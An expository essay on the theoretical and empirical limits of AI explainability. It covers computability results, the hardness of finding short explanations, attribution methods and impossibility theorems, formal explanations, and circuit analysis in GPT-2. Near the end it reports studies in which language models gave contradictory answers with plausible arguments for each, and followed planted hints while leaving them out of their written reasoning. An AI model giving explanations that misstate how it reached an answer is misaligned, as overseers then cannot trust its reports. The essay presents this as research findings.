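He has a better case if, as he suggests, the ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that the decision is correct. In his example, a chess program explains its queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. But why the program chose a move is a different question from whether the move was good. If the program blunders, nobody can prove that its move was correct, though a programmer may be able to explain exactly why the program played it.

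### Rice's theorem and Chaitin's theorem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general result about properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

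For example, suppose an algorithm could tell whether any program ever approves a loan. To find out whether a program P stops, we could write a new program that first runs P and then approves every application. The new program approves a loan only if P stops, so the algorithm would solve Turing's problem, which no algorithm can do. The same argument works for other properties.

Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't prevent people from analyzing a particular program. For example, a program whose only instruction is "approve" can easily be shown to approve loans. The theorem also doesn't apply to networks that always stop and have finitely many inputs. It becomes relevant if a language model can run code and keep unlimited notes, because such a system could simulate any program. Engineers already face this problem with ordinary software, and many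 of their checking tools can answer "unknown".

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Most long strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. In the early 1970s, Gregory Chaitin proved that a consistent theory with recognizable axioms and enough arithmetic can't prove that any particular string beyond a certain length has no program much shorter than itself.

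Suppose set theory proved that some string has a complexity above a billion bits. A program could search the proofs in set theory for the first such proof, then print the string. That program would fit on a few pages, so the string's complexity would be far below a billion bits. The program's steps would give a proof of this in set theory, so set theory would be inconsistent.

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) repeats a common but mistaken description of this result, that a theory can't prove theorems containing more information than its axioms. Even a simple theory of arithmetic proves n = n for every number n, including numbers with a billion random digits.

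Chaitin's theorem limits our ability to prove that something has no short description. By the same argument, set theory can't prove of any particular network that every program with the same outputs is more than a billion bits long. This makes it harder to prove that a system is unexplainable, at least if "unexplainable" means having no short exact description. The obstacle disappears if the description must also give its answers within a fixed time, because one could in principle run every short program for that long and check its outputs. An explanation that people can follow has to meet some time limit of this kind.

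### Must an exact account be as long as the model?

Yampolskiy's stronger argument is about length. He imagines a network that decides on loans using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that includes all the facts and weights is a copy of the model. One that mentions only the two most important facts is easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. He supports this with a counting argument. There are 2^N strings of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. That is true, but it doesn't show that any particular trained network is one of the strings that can't be shortened.

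Rao makes the argument precise by treating a model as a function f and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. If K(g) is less than K(f), then g and f must give different outputs for at least one input. Otherwise the shortest program for g would also compute f, and K(f) would be no greater than K(g). This holds for every possible method of explanation and depends on no unproved conjecture.

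The answer depends on what counts as an explanation. Rao assumes that an explanation could replace the model, and that Kolmogorov complexity corresponds to "the minimal cognitive resources needed to understand the function's behavior". The seven-piece chess tablebase is a counterexample. A fairly short program can regenerate every entry from the rules of chess, so the program is an exact equivalent of the tablebase, but nobody can explain the tablebase's longest wins.

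An explanation can also be shorter than the shortest equivalent program and still be true, if it doesn't reproduce every output. A mechanic can truthfully explain why an engine stopped without predicting its exact temperature.

Rao's theorem also does not rule out approximate accounts, because it guarantees only that the account and the model disagree on at least one input. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a blog post about his work, gives the example of a model that classifies scans of the retina. A simple account could match the model on every realistic scan and differ only on physically impossible combinations of measurements. This is reassuring only while the inputs stay similar. A new group of patients or a new sensor could produce scans on which the account fails, and an attacker could search for such scans.

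Rao also argues that the length of a good approximation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. His calculation divides the range of each input into parts and stores one output for every combination, so ten parts and a hundred inputs require 10^100 stored values. But this count applies to one crude method. If the output depends on only one of the inputs, ten values are enough. Rao also gives a lower bound that is supposed to hold for all functions of a certain smoothness, but it fails for a constant function, which has a short and exact description.

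He concludes that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can follow, and negligible error all at once. The theorem about length doesn't establish this by itself, since a disagreement on one input out of 10^231 would be negligible for most purposes.

### How hard it is to find a short explanation

A short explanation may exist but be infeasible to find. *Explainability via Short Formulas* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2022) defines the task of explaining why a formula is true in some situation as finding the shortest formula that is also true there and implies the original.

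They illustrate the idea with the polynomial x⁵ − 2x⁴ − x³ − 5x² − 2x − 3, which is positive when x is 4. The shortest explanation is x − 3, which is also positive when x is 4. Whenever x − 3 is positive, so is the polynomial, because the polynomial equals (x − 3)(x² + 1)(x² + x + 1) and the last two factors are always positive.

Computer scientists classify such tasks by how the work grows with the size of the input. A problem is in P if an algorithm can solve it in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of that size. It is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. The class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP, contains questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some quickly checked condition holds?" Finding a short explanation fits this form, because we ask whether there is a short formula that works in every situation. A problem is complete for a class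 if it belongs to the class and a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class.

Jaakkola and colleagues proved that, for the logic of "and", "or" and "not", deciding whether an explanation of at most a given length exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. They also wrote a program that finds the shortest explanations. It can explain, for example, why an arrangement of queens on a chessboard does or doesn't solve the puzzle of placing them so that none attacks another. The program's running time grew exponentially with the size of the puzzle.

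The same difficulty arises for neural networks. A natural explanation of the loan model's decision would be the smallest set of facts about the applicant that guarantees it, whatever the other facts are. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that finding such a set is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete for networks with several layers.

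*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard it is to find circuits, the parts of a network that researchers think carry out particular tasks. Finding a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network is NP-complete if the outputs must match on one given input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if they must match on every possible input. Keeping the network shallow doesn't make this much easier, and several kinds of approximation are also hard.

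But an algorithm can quickly find a circuit that works for a given input, along with one neuron whose removal breaks it. Such a circuit may contain many neurons that it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues think some current methods find circuits like this, which would explain why those circuits are often useful but neither as small as possible nor accurate on new inputs.

All these results are about the worst case. Some networks make the search very hard, but trained networks might have a structure that makes it easier. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this, though they think the evidence so far is against it. A result that is hard to find isn't necessarily hard to understand. Factoring a large number can be very difficult, but anyone can check the factors by multiplying them.

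### What these results assume

Rice's theorem, Chaitin's theorem and the argument about length don't depend on any conjecture about the speed of algorithms. The proofs of NP-completeness and Σ₂ᵖ-completeness don't either, but to conclude from them that no fast algorithm exists, we have to assume that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. If P = NP, every problem in NP and Σ₂ᵖ has a fast algorithm, so short explanations can be found quickly. To conclude that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, we need the further conjecture that NP and Σ₂ᵖ differ.

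Adolfi and colleagues' result about shallow networks uses another notion, W[1]-hardness. If a problem is W[1]-hard, that is evidence that it stays hard even when certain features, such as the number of layers, are small, assuming a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP.

None of these results assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. The hypothesis stated that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI's algorithm needs fewer, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another that also needs fewer.

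The refutation removed one reason to believe that W[1]-hard problems are hard, because the hypothesis would have implied that they are. As Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a consequence of a false hypothesis can still be true. He adds that the new algorithm gives nothing new for some other famous problems in NP, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. It has no practical use for 3-SAT either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

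### The consistent reasoning paradox

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, connect consistency, error and explanation more directly. They use "consistent reasoning" to mean that an AI that answers one wording of a problem correctly also answers every equivalent wording correctly. This is a stronger requirement than avoiding self-contradiction.

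In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, each with its own rate per second. The problem is to find how long each treatment should last so that the total time is as short as possible. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2, the answer is to use only the second treatment, for two seconds. If both rates are 1/2, any split that adds up to two seconds is correct.

The difficulty arises because a question can describe the same number in many ways, including with a program that prints its digits. A simplified version of the argument uses a collection of problems with rates very close to 1/2, where only one problem is an exact tie. If each problem has a single wording, an AI can always be right by memorizing the wording of the tie and, for every other problem, reading digits until it sees which rate is higher.

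Now suppose the AI must answer every wording. Someone can write a question whose digit-printing program contains a copy of the AI. The program prints the digits of 1/2 for both rates while it runs the AI on that same question. When the AI answers, the program changes a later digit so that the treatment the AI used less becomes slightly faster, which makes the answer wrong. There are infinitely many such questions, and giving the AI more time or memory doesn't help.

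An AI can avoid these errors if it is allowed to answer "I don't know". It reads digits for a fixed time and gives up if it hasn't found a difference by then. With enough time, it solves every problem except the tie. But no method can tell in all cases whether an AI that always answers has made a mistake. Bastounis and colleagues show that even a checker that uses randomness can't guarantee better than even odds on every question.

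They also show that an AI can give a correct answer that it can't explain. In a similar simplified version, the digit-printing program searches for a proof in set theory that some particular answer to its own question is correct. If it finds one, it changes a digit to make that answer wrong. Set theory would then prove that the answer is correct and, because the program's steps can be checked in set theory, also prove that it is wrong. So if set theory is consistent, the program never finds a proof, the rates are equal, and every split is correct, but set theory can't prove that any particular split is correct.

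Bastounis and colleagues define a "logically correct explanation" as a proof in standard set theory, so this is a limit on what can be proved in that theory. Anyone who accepts that the theory is consistent can still see why the rates are equal and every split is correct. The AI could give the same explanation if it were allowed the same assumption.

The result also has limited relevance to current chatbots. The questions that are certain to defeat an AI can be about as long as its own program, plus at most 3,300 characters of MATLAB code. A chatbot with a limited input length couldn't read a question that contained all its weights. Bastounis and colleagues reply that an AI with human-level intelligence must accept questions of any length, because a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of 00...01 however many zeros it had. But a person would die before reaching the end of a long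 enough number, and would do no better than an AI with a question that contained billions of weights. Bastounis and colleagues add that the question needs to include only the part of the AI's code that does arithmetic, but a neural network may not have a separate part for that.

### Can a system vouch for itself?

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what a system can prove about its own reasoning. Suppose an AI accepts only what it can prove in set theory. If set theory is consistent, the AI can't prove that its methods will never lead to a contradiction. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that such a theory can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. So the AI can't use set theory to justify a general policy of trusting its own proofs, or those of a copy of itself.

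This doesn't make the AI unreliable, and others can still vouch for it. Gentzen, for example, proved Peano arithmetic consistent using a principle from outside it. The AI can also prove many particular facts about itself, such as that its program always answers a short question within a certain number of steps.

A proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, since an inconsistent theory could prove the same thing.

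Most questions about whether to trust an AI aren't about consistency. For example, a bank may want to know whether its loan model rejects people because of where they live. The model could do this without ever contradicting itself, so the bank has to examine how the model's decisions depend on applicants' addresses.

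## Explaining a single output of a learned model

A bank that suspects its loan model of rejecting people because of where they live can check how much one rejected applicant's address contributed to the decision. Many popular tools do this by computing an attribution, which assigns each input a share of the model's output. Their designers call the better methods "complete" and "consistent", but these words have different meanings in logic.

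### Shares that add up

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution relative to a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. For an input x and baseline x′, the attribution gives each component of x a number for its contribution to the difference between the model's outputs F(x) and F(x′).

The obvious measure of an input's contribution is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly. But suppose a model with one input has an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, so the only input gets no credit for an output it is entirely responsible for. The method of Sundararajan and colleagues, integrated gradients, avoids this by averaging the gradient along the straight line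 from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The shares add up to exactly F(x) − F(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. This is the completeness axiom, which Sundararajan and colleagues describe as a check that the method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting".

Completeness in this sense is like accounting. When friends split a restaurant bill, their payments are complete if they cover the total, regardless of who ate what. A complete explanation must leave out nothing relevant, which is a much stronger requirement.

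The word "consistency" comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who introduced the widely used method SHAP. It treats each input as either present or absent, and an absent input gets no fixed value, so SHAP averages the model's output over the values it might have had. The share of input i is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

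The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, n is the number of inputs, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. In other words, SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, records how much the output changes when it adds i, and averages that change over all possible orders.

The consistency property concerns how attributions change between two models. Suppose a bank changes its model so that income makes at least as much difference as before, whichever of the other inputs are present. Then income's share must not go down. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) reports that an earlier method for models built from decision trees fails to satisfy this property. A model that contradicts itself can still have attributions that are consistent in this sense.

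Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only shares that are consistent, add up to the output and give nothing to absent inputs. This result depends on treating each input as either present or absent, so it does not establish SHAP as the one correct method. For example, a model might return the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the whole output to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from baseline to input, while Shapley values give each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". They also argued that integrated gradients was uniquely justified. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to those claims,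 and offer different sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients.

### Two models with the same attribution

Even when the methods agree, their answer can hide what matters. Consider two models with two inputs each:

f = x₁x₂ and g = (x₁ + x₂)/2

Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). For f, the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α at the point (α, α) on the line from the baseline to the input, so the share of x₁ is ∫₀¹ α dα = 1/2. For g, the gradient with respect to x₁ is 1/2 everywhere, so the share is also 1/2. Shapley values, with absent inputs set to the baseline, give the same result. In f, the first input added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each input's average over the two orders is 1/2. In g, each input contributes 1/2 in either order.

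| | f = x₁x₂ | g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Output at the input (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Share of x₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share of x₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Output if x₁ becomes 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The attributions are identical and complete, but the models work differently. In f, losing either input eliminates the whole output, while in g each input contributes half independently. Someone who saw only the attributions couldn't say what would happen if x₁ were 0, which is the kind of question that tests understanding. The consistency property doesn't apply to this pair, because x₁ makes less difference in f than in g when x₂ is absent and more when x₂ is present.

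*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) treats completeness as too restrictive an axiom and builds attributions without it. The paper also points out that completeness only makes sense for a chosen baseline. One set of attributions can't add up to F(x) − F(x′) for every baseline x′ unless the model's output never changes.

### No better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that pairs like f and g exist for practically any question about how a model responds to changes in an input.

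The theorem applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Here, a method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

Suppose a model's score depends only on income. The baseline applicant earns $20,000 and scores 0.2, and the applicant whose score we want to explain earns $50,000 and scores 0.6. The other inputs don't affect the score, so they get no share, and by completeness income's share must be 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. But the score might rise steadily between the two incomes, or it might peak at $45,000 and be falling by $50,000. Income's share is 0.4 in both cases, so the applicant can't tell from it whether a raise would help her. Conversely, if we change only the score at $20,000, the share changes even though the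 model treats people who earn about $50,000 exactly as before.

Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide between two hypotheses about the model near a given input, such as "the score is rising" and "the score is falling". Let p be her worst-case probability of being right when the first hypothesis is true, and q the same for the second. By the theorem, p + q is at most 1. Tossing a coin would do as well, since it gives 1/2 + 1/2.

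The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its actual value, and that the baseline includes values outside the range the question is about. It also assumes that the model comes from a class rich enough to contain variants with a few extra bends, like the score that peaks at $45,000. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and for them the attributions are reliable.

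This result concerns the worst case, so training may still produce mostly well-behaved networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and asked, for individual inputs, whether the output would be higher on average if the input went up rather than down, and whether the output reacts strongly to small changes in the input. They found the true answers by changing the input and running the network again.

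SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did much better. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, but the questions were about single pixels, and few people need to know whether brightening one pixel would raise the output. The tabular results matter more because people use attributions there to decide what to change. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, but values near zero don't show that.

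They advise deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. To find out whether f or g needs x₁, it is enough to set x₁ to 0 and check the output. For ten inputs, and a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs do, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a small effect more than 90 percent of the time, without false alarms. A computer can often handle that many runs, but the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

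Rankings of inputs can also change when a model is retrained. Income and the ratio of debt to income usually go together, so two training runs on the same data can produce equally good models, one relying mostly on income and the other mostly on the ratio. A ranking that stays the same across both runs must misdescribe one of the models, unless it ranks the two inputs as tied. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) call a ranking "complete" if it orders all the inputs without ties, which is yet another sense of the word. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68 percent. They conclude that rankings from a single model are unreliable, which is true if the bank wants to learn about lending in general. But a rejected applicant wants to know about the particular model the bank used on her, and a ranking can be faithful to that model even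 if retraining would have produced a different one.

### Explanations with a guarantee

Another approach identifies which inputs were enough to determine the output, rather than assigning each input a share of it. In *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022) illustrate the need for this with two friends who apply for loans at the same bank. The bank's AI rejects Clive, and the reasons given are that he is between 30 and 45 and earns between $50,000 and $70,000. It approves Bessie's loan, and the reasons given are the same. For some datasets and models, researchers found such conflicts in up to 99.7 percent of cases.

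An abductive explanation is a minimal set of inputs that guarantees the output. As long as these inputs keep their actual values, the output stays the same whatever values the others take, and removing any input from the set would break this guarantee. If Clive's age and income guaranteed a rejection, the bank could not have approved Bessie with the same age and income.

This approach can distinguish f from g. Suppose the bank approves a loan if the output is at least 1/2, and each input lies between 0 and 1. For an applicant with inputs (1, 1), both inputs are needed to guarantee approval under f, but either one is enough under g. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also define contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of inputs that could reverse the decision if changed. Here f has two, {x₁} and {x₂}, and g has only {x₁, x₂}. In general, each abductive explanation is a minimal set that shares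 at least one input with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa.

A simple procedure for finding an abductive explanation starts with all the inputs and drops each one in turn unless that would break the guarantee. The resulting set is minimal but not always the smallest possible, since a different order might have led to a smaller one. Finding the smallest set is even harder.

A person can follow every step of a decision tree, a kind of model that people regard as easy to read, and may still not see which steps mattered. The tree applies a series of questions to the input, and the natural explanation of its output is the list of answers that led there. *No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) gives an example with a tree for tic-tac-toe positions. The path to one output has five answers, but just two of them are enough to guarantee the output. In some trees, a path tests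 every feature of the input although a single one would be enough.

The guarantee is hard to compute for neural networks. A program has to prove that no combination of values for the free inputs changes the output, and this problem is NP-complete for a neural network. In 2022 Marques-Silva and Ignatiev reported that efficient methods existed for several simpler kinds of model but not for neural networks. Researchers have since made progress, partly by weakening the guarantee to cover only small changes to the free inputs.

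In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) first try to prove the guarantee for a smaller network. They make it by merging units that behave alike, in a way that ensures its possible outputs include all those of the original. If the proof fails, they split some of the merged units and try again. This took an average of two minutes per image for handwritten digits, 20 minutes for small photographs and almost three hours for traffic signs. The popular method Anchors, which samples possible changes instead of proving the guarantee, took about a second or less. But at most a quarter of its explanations guaranteed the output, and for the photographs only 3 percent did.

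Explanations that come with a guarantee are long. For the handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, Bassan and colleagues needed 204 pixels on average within their time limit. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method that can discard many pixels at once, and reports explanations of 224 pixels for one digit network and 114 for another. Both networks are tiny (the first has two hidden layers of ten units each). The guarantee also covers only images in which each pixel outside the explanation changes by at most 0.05, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. If those pixels could take any value, the explanations would stay the same size or grow.

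A person would probably learn little from a list of 224 pixels. The guarantee fails if any one of them is removed, but the list doesn't show how the pixels work together or why the network treats them as a 7. The tablebase has the same limitation. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept that a set can be too large for people to grasp, and mention methods that shorten it by letting the output change in a small fraction of cases. This weakens the guarantee, which was the main reason to prefer these explanations.

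### What users and courts want

In 2013 Todd Kulesza and colleagues used a program that recommends songs to study how truthful and how detailed an explanation ordinary users need. They distinguished an explanation's soundness, which is how truthfully it describes the program, from its completeness, which is how much of the program it describes. One group of participants got explanations that were high on both, and another got explanations that were moderate on both. A third group got truthful explanations that left a lot out, and a fourth got explanations that covered nearly everything but simplified how the program worked. The researchers then examined how well the participants understood the program's choices.

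Completeness helped more than soundness. Participants with more complete explanations understood the program more accurately and were more likely to think the explanations were worth the effort of reading. They found explanations with very low soundness more demanding and stopped trusting them. The study was small and the program had few parts, so the results don't show that people would welcome a complete account of a large neural network. But they are good reason to doubt the common assumption that users always want the shortest explanation.

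The Court of Justice of the European Union decided a similar question in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and she wanted to know what that covered.

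The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must disclose that information to the responsible authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

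The court thus judged an explanation by whether the customer could follow it. Its suggestion about different data also favors some technical methods over others. By the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP values can't be relied on to reveal how different data would have changed the score. A contrastive explanation does reveal this, and so does running the model again with altered data. Such an answer may still not explain the principles behind the score, since a customer may learn that one more year at the same address would have been enough without learning why time at an address affects the score.

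### When the model explains itself

A language model can generate an explanation of its output in ordinary words, which people understand much more easily than a list of pixels. But it is difficult to check whether the explanation accurately describes how the model produced the output.

One precondition is that the model's answers don't contradict each other. Researchers test this by asking the same question in different words, or by asking questions whose answers constrain each other, and counting the contradictions. This is closer to consistency in logic than SHAP's consistency property is, but it is a matter of degree and covers only the questions asked. No test could cover every wording, and the consistent reasoning paradox suggests that for some problems no model could pass the test on every wording.

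In 2025 Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", each in a separate conversation. Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. This was rare in the strongest reasoning models of the time and more common in smaller ones. Such a contradiction casts doubt on the explanations as well as the answers, because if a model argues for whichever answer it has already settled on, its argument isn't the reason for the answer.

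Agreement between answers doesn't show that an explanation is true either, since a model could give the same false reason every time. Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed a more direct test in 2023, called counterfactual simulatability. It measures whether someone who has read a model's explanation can predict the model's answers to related questions. If the explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect the model to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the second answer is correct. Chen and colleagues measured how often such predictions were right. They also measured how varied the questions covered by an explanation were, because an explanation that merely restates the answer would never mislead anyone.

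In tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models' explanations often led to wrong predictions about what the models would do. Explanations that people found more convincing did not lead to more accurate predictions. Developers who train a model to give explanations that people like therefore can't expect the explanations to become truer.

Later results are mixed. In 2025 Harry Mayne and colleagues asked language models how an input would have to change for the model to answer differently, which is the kind of information the European court had in mind. The models could usually produce an input that changed their answer, but they altered far more than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, they typically changed too little to get a different answer. In the same year researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. Reasoning models often followed the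 hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so a reader of that reasoning would have wrongly expected the model to give the same answer without the hint.

In 2026 Mayne and colleagues reported more encouraging results with newer models. An observer who read a model's explanation predicted its answers to altered questions better than one who did not. The model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, which suggests that they draw on some information about the model that outsiders lack. A minority of the explanations were still badly misleading, and a reader who sees only one explanation can't tell whether it is one of them without trying some of the altered questions.

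## Explaining the inner workings of a learned model

Someone who doubts a model's explanation of itself can use mechanistic interpretability to examine what the network computes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines this field as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Some of its methods only observe a network, while others change part of it and record the effect. Changing parts gives better evidence about causes because, as Woodward argued, an explanation should let us say what would happen under an intervention.

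Researchers often look for circuits, which are parts of a network that carry out one task. They choose a behavior, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, and write many inputs that produce it, along with similar inputs that don't. They then switch off parts of the network, or replace their activations with those from the contrasting inputs, and measure how much the behavior changes. They discard the parts that make little difference and keep the rest as the circuit, much as Strevens's procedure removes statements that make no difference to an event.

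### Mary, John and GPT-2

A much-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates for *Interpretability in the Wild*, and the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3 percent of them.

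A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. On average, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains a block of units like those in the chess network described earlier, along with 12 attention heads. An attention head moves information between words. At each word, it gives that word and the earlier ones weights that add up to 1, then passes on a mixture of their information in those proportions. A head "attends" to the words that get the largest weights.

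Wang and colleagues also wrote contrasting sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name occurs twice, so there is no single right answer. For each head, they ran the model on an original sentence but replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution from a contrasting sentence. For a few heads in the last layers, this changed the output a lot. They then used the same method to find the heads that influence those, and continued back towards the input.

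The resulting circuit has 26 heads, and most of its work consists of three steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that this name has occurred before.
2. Other heads pass this on to the end of the sentence, where it steers the last group away from "John".
3. The last group, the name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested these descriptions separately. For example, if the name movers copy names, they should copy any name. In more than 95 percent of trials, the name fed to a name mover was among the five words it promoted most, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

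When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers at once, the difference between the model's scores for the two names shrank by only 5 percent, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the circuit includes eight of these backups. The researchers suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

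### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Backup heads make it hard to tell whether a circuit includes all the relevant parts of the model, so Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. For any set of parts, let F be the average difference between the two names' logits when only those parts are working. To switch off a head, they replaced its activation with its average over the contrasting sentences. Setting it to zero would be arbitrary, because later parts of the network may rely on its usual value.

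| Criterion | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(C) is close to F(M) | They differ by 0.46, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's 3.56 |
| Completeness | For every set K of heads in C, F(C without K) is close to F(M without K) | Close for random sets and for whole groups of heads, but up to 3.09 apart for sets found by a targeted search |
| Minimality | For every head v in C, there is a set K such that removing v as well as K changes F(C) noticeably | Every head changes it by at least 1% of 3.56 |

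Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only one of them is faithful but incomplete. If we switch off that mechanism, the circuit can no longer produce the answer, but the model still can. We also need the set K to test for minimality, because removing a part of one mechanism makes no difference until the other is off.

This sense of "completeness" is much closer to the completeness of an explanation than SHAP's is. The circuit did not meet this standard. For the worst sets of heads, it differed from the model by 87 percent of the original effect, and Wang and colleagues usually could not interpret those sets.

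Faithfulness alone would have been misleading. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the model, closer than the full circuit, but it did much worse once the researchers removed random sets or whole groups of heads.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyzes the problem by treating connections as logic gates. If two paths feed an OR gate, switching off either one alone changes nothing, so a search that removes parts one at a time can overlook a path. To find it, researchers do the opposite. They start from a contrasting input, where both paths are off, and restore one of them, which is enough to turn the gate on. With an AND gate, removing one path has an effect but restoring only one does not, so a search needs both kinds of experiment. In the language models examined, OR gates typically linked backup paths.

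Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict how the model would fail on new sentences. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something away, and the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4 percent. Predicting a new failure is good evidence of understanding, although the researchers concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

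### What the 87 percent depends on

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) measured the same circuit again and found that small changes to the method could greatly change its faithfulness score. When they switched off individual connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100 percent, meaning the circuit favored the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when they swapped in activations from single contrasting sentences instead of averages. Some combinations of choices produced scores below zero, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name.

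Scores also varied from sentence to sentence under the same method. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. So even when the average is 87 percent, the circuit may do far too much or far too little on many sentences.

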